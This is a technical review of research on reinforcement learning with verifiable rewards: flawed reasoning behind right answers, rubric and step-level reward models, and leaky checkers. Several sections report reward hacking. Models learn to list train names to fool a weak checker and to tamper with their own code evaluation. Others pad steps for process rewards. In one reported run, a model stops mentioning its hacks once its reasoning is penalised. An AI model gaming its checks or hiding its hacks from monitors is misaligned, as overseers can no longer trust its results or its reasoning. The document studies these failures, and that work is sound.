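The annotators judged the reasoning unsound in 152 of this model's 403 right answers, or 38%. Unsound reasoning was more common on harder problems. In the pooled right answers of this model and a second one, the share was 14% on MATH-500 and 53% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The 53% figure is close to an earlier finding, cited in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), that up to 51.8% of right answers to such problems had invalid reasoning behind them. Some of these flaws are minor, though, such as forgetting to rule out zero, which is much less serious than stating an answer without deriving it.

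Larger models made such mistakes too. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which every correct answer from their small model had come from flawed reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. The annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than usual because the researchers chose problems prone to false positives. Some of o4-mini's solutions were so short that the annotators had trouble judging them.

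### Does the model remember the answer?

A model could produce a Miracle Step if it had already learned the answer in its initial training. To test this, the researchers had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. By comparison, on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

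For problems with Miracle Steps, the figure was 83%, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. This fits the idea that the model jumps to a memorised answer when its derivation fails. But the sample had only 21 Miracle Steps, so the gap amounts to about four cases. Having the right answer among 64 candidates also doesn't show that the model memorised it, since the model might have narrowed down the range from clues in the problem. Mang and colleagues describe the link with memorisation as a correlation.

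### Grading the whole solution

To discourage flawed solutions, Mang and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong reward with a grade for the whole solution. Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The rubrics allow any valid method but require solutions to justify their steps, check conditions such as non-zero denominators, and prove general claims. Gemini then graded sample solutions, and the researchers trained another 4-billion-parameter model, the *rubric reward model*, to imitate those grades and supply the reward.

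The rubric model scored 0.69 at detecting flawed solutions, measured by the F1 score, which accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms and is 1 when there are none. Qwen3-4B scored 0.55 when simply given the list of flaws, and an existing reward model that scores individual steps got 0.38. The rubric model was still far from reliable, since 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

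The table compares the policies trained with each reward. *Verified pass@1024* is the chance that at least one of 1,024 solutions has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts.

| Measure | Right-or-wrong reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024, verified pass@1024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle Steps, by Gemini's count | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions, by Gemini's count | 232 | 113 |
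| Irrelevant errors, by Gemini's count | 67 | 118 |
| Sound right answers, by the annotators' count | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed right answers, by the annotators' count | 152 | 153 |

The headline result is a 71% fall in Miracle Steps, as counted by Gemini. But those counts exclude every solution that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, so they miss the flaws that the rubric can't detect. In the annotators' sample, the number of right answers with flawed reasoning hardly changed. Their share fell from 38% to 33% because the rubric reward produced more solutions with sound reasoning. The rubric reward also seems to have replaced some serious flaws with harmless slips in longer solutions.

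Gemini also judges solutions more harshly than the paper suggests. It caught 295 of the 304 solutions that annotators considered flawed, but it also flagged 93 that they considered sound, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong. The rate was similar for both policies, so the comparison between them is still reasonably fair. The benefit of using rubrics is harder to separate from the benefit of Gemini's own mathematical ability, because Gemini wrote the rubrics and graded the training examples. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't measure the effect on calibration.

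### Multiple-choice questions in medicine

Lucky answers are much more common when there are only a few options. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe training a 32-billion-parameter medical model with GRPO entirely on multiple-choice questions. They saw that the model could pick the right letter after an illogical or factually wrong argument and receive the same accuracy reward as for a sound one.

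On a multiple-choice medical question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time. A group of eight guesses contains at least one right answer 90% of the time, so GRPO usually reinforces a lucky guess, along with any false medical claims in the reasoning before it. On the AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, eight random guesses would include the right one less than 1% of the time.

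GRPO raised Gazal-R1's accuracy on three of four medical benchmarks, for example from 79.3% to 81.6% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro. Adly and colleagues didn't measure how many of those answers had sound reasoning. The percentages they quote for flawed reasoning come from studies of other models.

The fault is in the reward, though they partly blame GRPO itself and suggest that PPO could do better with a reward model that judges the reasoning. Mang and colleagues found the same problem with PPO, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with a reward from a model that assesses whole proofs.

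### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Programming tasks are harder to solve by guessing, but a test suite can accept a wrong program. If a checker accepts wrong answers at random 10% of the time, the damage is limited because wrong answers still earn less reward on average than right ones. But if a test suite has a gap, the same wrong program passes every time and earns as much reward as a correct one.

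Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect on GRPO with MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A later project had added about 105 more tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks, in five 400-step runs with the original tests as the reward and five with the added tests.

Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the added tests, 48% were wrong. The rest failed because of quirks in the tests. The false positives inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points but did almost no harm to what the model learned. On new tasks, the model trained with the better tests scored only 0.2 points higher.

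The share of false positives also didn't grow during training. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and Zhang found no sign that the model had learned to look for gaps in the tests. This is reassuring for short tasks and small models, though 400 steps may be too few for an exploit to develop. Developers can also predict before training which tasks will produce false positives. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. This count was a good predictor.

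False positives can do more harm if they become more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which the average reward rises while true correctness falls. Suppose right answers drop from 50% to 45% of all answers, while wrong answers that pass rise from 5% to 30% of all answers. The average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.75, and a developer watching only the reward would think the model was improving.

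### Learning to exploit the checker

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in a logic task. The model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A weak checker tests only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly. A model can satisfy it by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a rule that could classify other trains.

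A stricter checker renames the trains before testing the answer, so a list of the old names fails while a real rule still works. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with each checker. For the copy trained with the weak checker, the rewards from the two checkers began to diverge around step 250. By step 500, that copy scored about 3.5 points higher on the weak checker than on the strict one, out of a maximum of 10. For the copy trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero.

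Finished models also gave such answers. GPT-5-mini did so on 83 of 1,000 tasks at its highest reasoning setting and on none at its lowest. Models that Helff and colleagues believe had no RLVR training never did. But the researchers had to infer how OpenAI trained its models, so the controlled training runs are better evidence of the cause.

Models can also learn to interfere with the test. In one experiment, researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment with a flaw that let the model's code tamper with its own evaluation. The prompt didn't mention the flaw, and before training fewer than one response in 1,000 tried to exploit it. In every run, the exploit became dominant within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, 79% of responses to test problems passed only because of the exploit. Another 14% solved the problem but tried to tamper with the evaluation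 anyway.

GRPO can spread a rare exploit quickly. With 16 rollouts per group, an exploit that was the only rollout to pass got an advantage of +3.87. When the researchers excluded all successful exploits from the updates, a few still appeared after training, probably because correct programs that also contained a tampering attempt continued to earn full reward. Penalising the exploits reduced them to about zero.

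Zhang's model may have avoided this because its false positives had little in common. A bug that passes the tests for one task usually doesn't help with another, but a list of names or a way to tamper with the evaluation works on every problem, so updates from many problems reinforce it.

### The case for outcome rewards

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers favours sound reasoning because sound reasoning succeeds more often. Let $p_c$ be the probability that a response's reasoning is sound, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer when it is, and $\beta$ the chance when it isn't. For large groups, they prove that the average GRPO advantages are

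$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{unsound}] = -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, sound reasoning gets a positive advantage on average and unsound reasoning a negative one. Wen and colleagues call this condition the *Logic Prior*. They accept that it can fail when a model has picked up biases or false beliefs that happen to lead to right answers.

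Even when the condition holds, training can reinforce a particular shortcut, because the theorem averages over all unsound reasoning. Suppose a model solves a problem in three ways:

| Reasoning | Share of responses | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 90% | +0.90 |
| A shortcut that usually works | 20% | 80% | +0.70 |
| Other unsound reasoning | 50% | 4% | −0.82 |

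Unsound reasoning as a whole gets an advantage of −0.39, as the theorem predicts, but the shortcut gets +0.70. Once the other unsound responses have disappeared, the shortcut's advantage turns negative because the shortcut is slightly less reliable than sound reasoning. But if the shortcut always works on the training problems, its advantage never turns negative.

Wen and colleagues' evidence uses *CoT-Pass@K*, a version of pass@k that counts a solution only if both its answer and its written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k after enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts.

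The difference arises because many of the base model's successes were lucky. On one AIME problem about a rhombus, the model assumed without justification that the shape was a square and put the centre in the wrong place, but still got the right answer of 480. This weakens the claim that RLVR only makes existing solutions easier to sample. However, the advantage was much smaller on MATH-500 and the 2023 AMC, and absent on Minerva. It was also absent for a mathematics model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before its RLVR training.

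The metric depends on an 8-billion-parameter judge, which checked each solution three times. Repeating the check reduces random errors, but it can't remove errors that the judge makes every time. A separate test supports the main result without relying on the judge. After fine-tuning on the trained model's solutions, the base model became almost as accurate as the trained model. Even among solutions that the judge had rejected, those from late in the DAPO run were better training material than earlier ones.

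Wen and colleagues also found a limit to this improvement. After 400 steps of their own DAPO run, the model got most training problems right almost every time, but on a typical one of these problems, only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning. GRPO can't correct the other 30%, because a group whose answers are all correct produces no update.

### Later tests of the reasoning

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short at different points and measured how likely the model already was to give its final answer. If the cuts don't change that likelihood, the model had settled on the answer before it began reasoning. They also tested whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

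One study trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. After training, the written reasoning mattered less for the answer on 19 of them and was less informative to another model on 17. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. This doesn't show that the reasoning was invalid, but on those tasks the reward put little pressure on the model to improve it. Fine-tuning on a small number of good solutions before reinforcement learning made the reasoning more useful on eight of the worst tasks.

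Other results are mixed. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that RLVR made the steps in solutions to school word problems more consistent with each other, but warns that a consistent argument can still be wrong. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), RLVR raised accuracy on problems combining text and images, but not the share of answers that were both right and supported by their reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 3.3 points, but training didn't change its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

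Together with Wen and colleagues' results, these tests suggest that outcome rewards improve reasoning mainly when a task can't be solved reliably without it. They do much less to teach a model to notice flaws in its own reasoning. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek report that models trained on final answers often declare a proof valid even when it contains obvious logical errors. Their own proof-writing model also tended to call its proofs correct when a separate verifier could easily find the flaws. A calibration test that scores only final answers would miss this overconfidence.

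## Scoring the reasoning steps

One remedy for right answers with bad reasoning is *process supervision*, which rewards or checks the reasoning steps as well as the final answer. Mang and colleagues' rubric reward, which reduced Miracle Steps, was a single grade for the whole solution. More often, researchers score each step separately with a *process reward model* (PRM), a neural network trained to judge steps.

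A *step label* records whether one step is right, given the steps before it. Suppose a problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14, but a model writes:

1. Call the numerator $x$, so the denominator is $3x-7$.
2. Then $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$.
3. Cross-multiplying gives $5x = 2(3x-7)$.
4. So $5x = 6x-7$.
5. So $x = 7$.

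The model didn't double the 7 in step 4, but the outcome reward of 0 doesn't show which step is wrong. If two of eight rollouts are right, all five steps of this one get an advantage of −0.58. Step labels mark steps 1 to 3 as right and step 4 as wrong.

### Lightman and colleagues' comparison

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known case for step labels. The researchers, at OpenAI, paid people to label about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. For most of the data, the labellers stopped at the first mistake. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict the label at the end of each step, and scored a whole solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step was right. If the five steps above got 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.20, the solution would score about 0.02.

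They compared this PRM with an outcome-supervised reward model, which learns to predict whether the final answer is right. Each model picked the best of many solutions from the same generator. The PRM's picks were right on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM was right on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

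The two models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller and fairer test. They trained small models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Models trained on step labels did better than outcome models at every amount of data. Outcome models also did better when their labels came from the large PRM than from a program that checked only the final answers. They attribute that gap to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

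They mostly showed labellers wrong answers that the current PRM had rated highly, rather than random solutions. These were in effect cases where the PRM was overconfident. In the small-scale tests, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels produce a PRM that is better at scoring finished solutions, but they didn't use it for reinforcement learning. That is a much harder test, because training rewards the policy for finding solutions that the PRM mistakenly scores highly.

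Later work has mostly tried to make the labels cheaper. One common method samples many continuations from a step and labels the step by how often they reach the right answer. But a continuation can recover from a mistake, so a wrong step can get a good label. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) instead had a 32-billion-parameter model check each step 16 times and took the majority verdict. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the majority verdict matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. The model didn't see the correct answers. Showing it the answers gave slightly worse training data, because it then tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly.

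### From step scores to advantages

Rahman and colleagues' PRM judges each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They tried four ways of using these judgements in GRPO:

- The verdict, 1 or 0, replaces the answer checker's reward, and every token still gets the same advantage.
- The reward is 0.6 times the verdict plus 0.4 times the share of steps judged right. The example solution earns 0.24 instead of 0.
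- The verdict sets the advantage, but the trainer changes it to zero on any step whose label disagrees with its sign.
- The advantage is 80% from the verdict and 20% from the step scores, added up from the current step to the end.

The table shows three of these applied to the example, assuming that the PRM also marks step 5 as wrong, every solution has five steps, and half the steps in the group are right.

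| Step | Label | Verdict only | Zero where the label disagrees | Verdict plus summed step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | −0.58 | 0 | −0.26 |
| 2 | right | −0.58 | 0 | −0.46 |
| 3 | right | −0.58 | 0 | −0.66 |
| 4 | wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.86 |
| 5 | wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.66 |

Zeroing the mismatched steps ensures that no sound step is penalised. The summed version puts the largest penalty on the mistake, but it also penalises step 3 as heavily as step 5, because each step's sum includes the errors that come after it.

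### DeepSeek's objections and the ways to please a scorer

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. A learned scorer also leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the training. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

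Other researchers have since documented the hacking. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), models have learned to add many correct but unnecessary steps, or to write very few, without getting more answers right. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes policies that repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. It proposes penalizing loops and letting an exact check of the final answer override the step score.

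*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that critiques other models' answers, with a process reward based on how well its critiques matched human ones. When this reward counted only how many of the human points were covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. The researchers then also penalised surplus critiques, but late in training the model began to repeat identical ones, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

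Adding up step scores makes padding especially profitable. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, call this the main cause of hacking with PRMs. Standard reinforcement learning values a step by the sum of all the rewards from that step on, so a longer response can collect more. They propose valuing it by the lowest score still to come, and giving zero to the steps after the weakest one. With invented scores for the example solution, and before subtracting any baseline, the two rules give:

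| Step | PRM's score | Sum of scores from here on | Weakest-step value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | +1.4 | −0.8 |
| 2 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| 3 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Under the sum, the first two steps have positive values even though the solution fails. If the model opened with ten more empty steps at +0.9 each, the first step's summed value would rise from +1.4 to +10.4, while its weakest-step value would stay at −0.8.

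In one paper's experiments, the process reward model (PRM) gave high scores to the thinking at the start of a response and low scores to mistakes in the solution. Because the reward was the sum of these scores, the policy learned to write fluent but empty thinking steps without ever solving the problem.

### Three replies

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on Lightman's labels and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models, computing advantages with RLOO. Training collapsed almost immediately when they summed the step scores, but with the weakest-step rule, the models matched those trained on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. Their best version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was also trained with checked answers for a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks.

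However, the rule favors short responses, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues saw policies that wrote a single step or none, and they changed how they computed the baseline to prevent the single-step case. They also saw training collapse within five updates because the answer checker accepted some long, repetitive responses as correct.

Rahman and colleagues rely on a better judge. Their PRM is a *generative verifier*, which writes out its assessment as text instead of producing only a number. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two versions of it and compared the results with ordinary RLVR:

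| Reward | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.9% |
| PRM that only labels the steps | 44.1% |
| PRM that explains each label | 47.4% |

The PRM that explained its labels worked better as a reward, although it was slightly worse at finding mistakes in a separate test. About two-thirds of its lead over RLVR comes from three competition sets with only 100 problems in total. The PRM also has twice as many parameters as the policy and learned from an even larger model, so some of the gain may come from its greater ability rather than from step checking. Random rewards produced no improvement in this set-up, which rules out the spurious gains that Shao and colleagues found with a closely related model.

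This result came from using the verdict alone, so the policy still got one reward per response. Rahman and colleagues also had to block several hacks, in which the policy padded the response with extra steps, cut the steps to very few, or added more solutions. They gave zero reward to any response with more than one final answer or with text after the answer.

In formal mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check the reasoning steps. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones, so there is no learned scorer for the model to exploit. Most reasoning models write their reasoning in ordinary language, which proof assistants cannot check.

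### Premature confidence

A step can also be valid without contributing to the answer. Yu and colleagues tested this by cutting the reasoning short. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to detect bad reasoning and then train against it.

Gai and colleagues cut each response at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they have the model answer immediately several times, and record how often it gives the answer that the full response reached. These frequencies form a *confidence trajectory*. If it climbs from 12% to 99%, for example, the reasoning seems to have led the model to its answer. If it is high from the start, the model had settled on the answer before reasoning, which they call *premature confidence*.

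They classify responses by the rank correlation between confidence and position in the response, and count a correlation below 0.4 as premature. This measures whether confidence rises, regardless of where it starts. A response whose confidence climbs steadily from 0.90 to 0.99 counts as gradual, while one that stays near 0.1 throughout counts as premature, even though the model was never confident.

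They applied this to two 32-billion-parameter models on four benchmarks. OpenAI's o3-mini then split each response into single statements and flagged those that misread the question or didn't follow from earlier ones. The table gives the average number of flaws per response:

| Benchmark | Premature | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA, common sense | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 2.78 | 2.50 |
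| LSAT, legal reasoning | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR, multi-step reasoning | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The link is strong on common-sense questions but weak on science and multi-step reasoning. On CSQA, it appears even among right answers, so it isn't explained only by wrong answers having worse reasoning. Among those right answers, with a cut-off of 0.5, o3-mini found flaws in 12.5% of the premature responses and 3.7% of the gradual ones.

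Some of the flags may be mistaken. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the model's own reasoning. The paper's example is a question about which idea James "might not like". The model reasoned that he would favour one option and then chose another, which seems sensible because the question asks what he would dislike. A second monitor, DeepSeek-R1, agreed with o3-mini 84% of the time on whether a CSQA response had any flaw, but two monitors can make the same mistake.

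Gai and colleagues also looked for premature confidence during GRPO training. They used Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. At some checkpoints, Qwen2.5-3B had stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation. When told to write out its thinking, one such model solved 59% of 100 problems and made 169 reasoning errors. A model that had kept reasoning solved 98% and made 2 errors.

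The first model also had far more responses that counted as premature, but that comparison is less informative. For Countdown, the researchers measured how often the early answers matched the *correct* answer, not the model's own. A response that never gets near the correct answer has a trajectory that stays at zero, so it counts as premature no matter how unsure the model was.

### Rewarding confidence that grows

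Gai and colleagues' training method, *progressive confidence shaping*, changes the GRPO advantage. During training they cut each rollout at six points and sample ten immediate answers at each. Let $c$ be the list of six shares that match the correct answer. The new advantage is

$$\tilde A = A - \eta\,\langle c, w\rangle, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5).$$

The angle brackets mean that each share is multiplied by its weight and the results added up, and $\eta$ sets the strength. Early matches lower the advantage and late ones raise it. With $\eta = 1$, the adjustment for four kinds of response is:

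| Response | Match with the correct answer at 0%, 20%, … 100% | Change in advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, reached gradually | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | +0.70 |
| Right from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Wrong from the start, and certain | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, after starting right | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | −0.70 |

The weights add up to zero, so a model that has the right answer from the start gets no bonus but also no penalty. More importantly for overconfidence, the method doesn't detect when a model is certain of a wrong answer from its first word. The model's early answers never match the correct one, so the method scores it as if it were guessing at random.

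The method nevertheless raised accuracy in every setting:

| Model and test | Measure | GRPO | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, hard Countdown | accuracy | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, easy Countdown | accuracy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science questions | accuracy | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | accuracy | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hard mathematics | accuracy | 32.2% | 35.1% |
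| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | pass@64 | 36.7% | 43.3% |

The AIME gain amounts to two of the 30 problems. Reasoning also improved. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 23.5% to 9.2% on hard Countdown, and from 58.3% to 43.4% for the smallest model on science questions.

Part of the large Countdown gain comes from partial credit. Even when every final answer in a group is wrong, shaping can reward a rollout whose intermediate answers are sometimes correct. Gai and colleagues removed this effect by shaping only the rollouts with correct final answers, and accuracy still rose, though by 24 points instead of 42.

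The 24 points come partly from pushing the policy further towards good responses it already gives, whereas the paper attributes them purely to discouraging early commitment. The method doesn't re-centre the advantages after adjusting them, so if all eight rollouts are right and gradual, each gets an advantage of +0.70. Plain GRPO would leave the policy unchanged in that case.

The bonus may also create a new incentive for the model to become worse at answering without reasoning. At the 0% mark, the model sees only the question, and a lower match there earns a larger bonus.

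Gai and colleagues explain that outcome rewards alone don't fix the problem because the model rarely reasons gradually on hard problems, where doing so would help most. GRPO therefore has little gradual reasoning to reinforce. They also found that, before any reinforcement learning, larger Qwen3 models showed premature confidence more often than smaller ones. A larger model's early confidence may be justified, because it knows more answers in advance.

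### Step labels from outcome-only training

Judging a solution well usually requires checking its steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train a step checker without step labels. In its method, TIPS, a model reads a finished solution, thinks about it, labels each step and predicts whether the solution is correct. The GRPO reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels get no reward of their own, but the same advantage applies to every token, so training reinforces whatever checking led to a right prediction.

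ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there is none. A model gets a high F1 score only if it does well on both flawed and sound solutions.

| Step checker | Where its step labels came from | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | sampled continuations | 28.9 |
| PRM on Lightman's labels, 7 billion | people | 56.5 |
| Rahman and colleagues, 14 billion | majority of 16 checks | 67.5 |
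| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | continuations and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before TIPS | none | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after TIPS | none | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, with a prompt only | none | 87.9 |

TIPS needed only 3,200 solutions, but written thinking was essential. When the researchers had another Qwen3-4B model output labels without thinking first, its F1 rose by 0.7 instead of 13.9.

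They support the method with a theorem. Let $Z$ be the model's written thinking, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ whether the solution is correct, and $R$ the model's internal reading of the solution before it thinks. The information that the thinking carries about the steps satisfies

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The terms on the right are the uncertainty about the verdict before thinking, an allowance for the verdict's error rate $P_e$, and the uncertainty that remains once the step labels are known. If the first term is 1 bit, the error rate is 10% (an allowance of 0.47 bits), and the last term is 0.1 bits, the thinking must carry at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

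That guarantee is weak. A yes-or-no verdict has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so the bound can never exceed 1 bit, while locating one mistake among eight equally likely steps takes 3 bits. The theorem therefore allows for a checker that can detect a mistake but not locate it.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at verdicts during training, but its F1 score on steps peaked early and then fell. Fan, Cong and colleagues think it had learned a shortcut for spotting wrong answers. The method also helped less on records of AI agents using tools, where a task can fail without any single step being clearly wrong.

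Better step checking hardly improved the choice between finished answers. When each checker picked the best of eight solutions, accuracy was 72.8% with the untrained thinking model and 73.3% after TIPS. The researchers didn't use TIPS as a reward for training a reasoning model, so its resistance to reward hacking is unknown. If its correctness labels come from final answers alone, it will learn to approve bad arguments that reach the right answer.

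### Agreement among rollouts

Comparing the solutions in a GRPO group may reveal weak reasoning with almost no extra computation. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) took 126 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in several ways. For each problem, they compared the correct solution most similar to the others with the correct solution least similar to them, without knowing which was which. The reasoning was unsound in 22% of the most similar solutions and 35% of the least similar.

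Their method, RoAR, adds a bonus for similarity to the rest of the group, but only for right answers. Half of the similarity score comes from shared words and half from closeness in meaning, as measured by another small model. They then checked 100 problems that four trained models had all answered correctly:

| Training | Unsound reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|
| DRA-GRPO, which rewards varied solutions | 37% |
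| GRPO | 32% |
| GRPO-CARE, which rewards agreement between reasoning and answer | 27% |
| GRPO with RoAR | 18% |

The evidence on accuracy is less convincing. In the main run, RoAR averaged 55.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for GRPO. Over three random seeds, including the main run's, the average gain was only 1.7 points. The other two seeds together must therefore have shown no gain, and probably a slight loss. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 1.4 points, smaller than the variation between seeds.

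Similarity is also an unreliable measure of soundness, as Son and colleagues acknowledge. If every rollout simplifies 16/64 by wrongly cancelling the sixes, they all get a high bonus. A valid but original solution gets a low bonus, and standard-deviation normalisation can turn a small difference into a large penalty. Suppose all six rollouts in a group are right, but five have a similarity of 0.8 and one has 0.7. Plain GRPO would make no update, whereas RoAR gives the unusual solution an advantage of −2.24, the same as the only wrong answer in a group of six would get.

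### Penalising what a model admits

All these methods reward or penalise written reasoning, and a model can respond by changing what it writes instead of what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate what happens when training puts pressure on written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that wasn't part of any production model.

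Over that run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

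Checking whether a step is valid is different from penalising a model for admitting that a step is unsupported. Suppose a model writes "I can't prove this, so I'll assume it" and then uses the assumption. A validity check should mark the step as wrong whether or not the model admits the gap, so the model gains nothing by leaving the admission out. If the scorer penalises suspicious wording instead, the model can avoid the penalty by changing its wording, and a monitor that reads the reasoning loses that warning.

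Process supervision can also reward concealment if the checker doesn't catch omissions. Instead of correcting a faulty step, a model can delete it and jump to the result, which scores better if the checker judges only the steps that are written. Mang and colleagues' rubrics guard against this by requiring solutions to justify their steps.

Gai and colleagues offer some evidence that rewarding reasoning needn't make it less transparent. They inserted misleading hints into mathematics problems and counted how often the model mentioned them. On AIME problems, the rate was 15.2% after GRPO and 22.2% with shaping, so the model still left most of the hints unmentioned. Their method scores the answers the model gives when its reasoning is cut short, so it doesn't directly reward hiding anything in the text.

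### Did anyone measure calibration?

These studies' main results don't include ECE or a Brier score. Lightman and colleagues' PRM gives a probability that every step is right, which would be a natural confidence score. But they tested only which solution it ranked highest, and halving all its probabilities would leave that ranking unchanged. ProcessBench likewise counts right and wrong labels, regardless of the checker's confidence.

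A reward for similarity might make a model's answers agree more often whether or not they are right. In Son and colleagues' main run, at least three of four samples gave the same answer on 48.8% of problems with RoAR and 48.7% with GRPO. Agreement was therefore nearly the same, but the paper doesn't report how often the shared answer was wrong.

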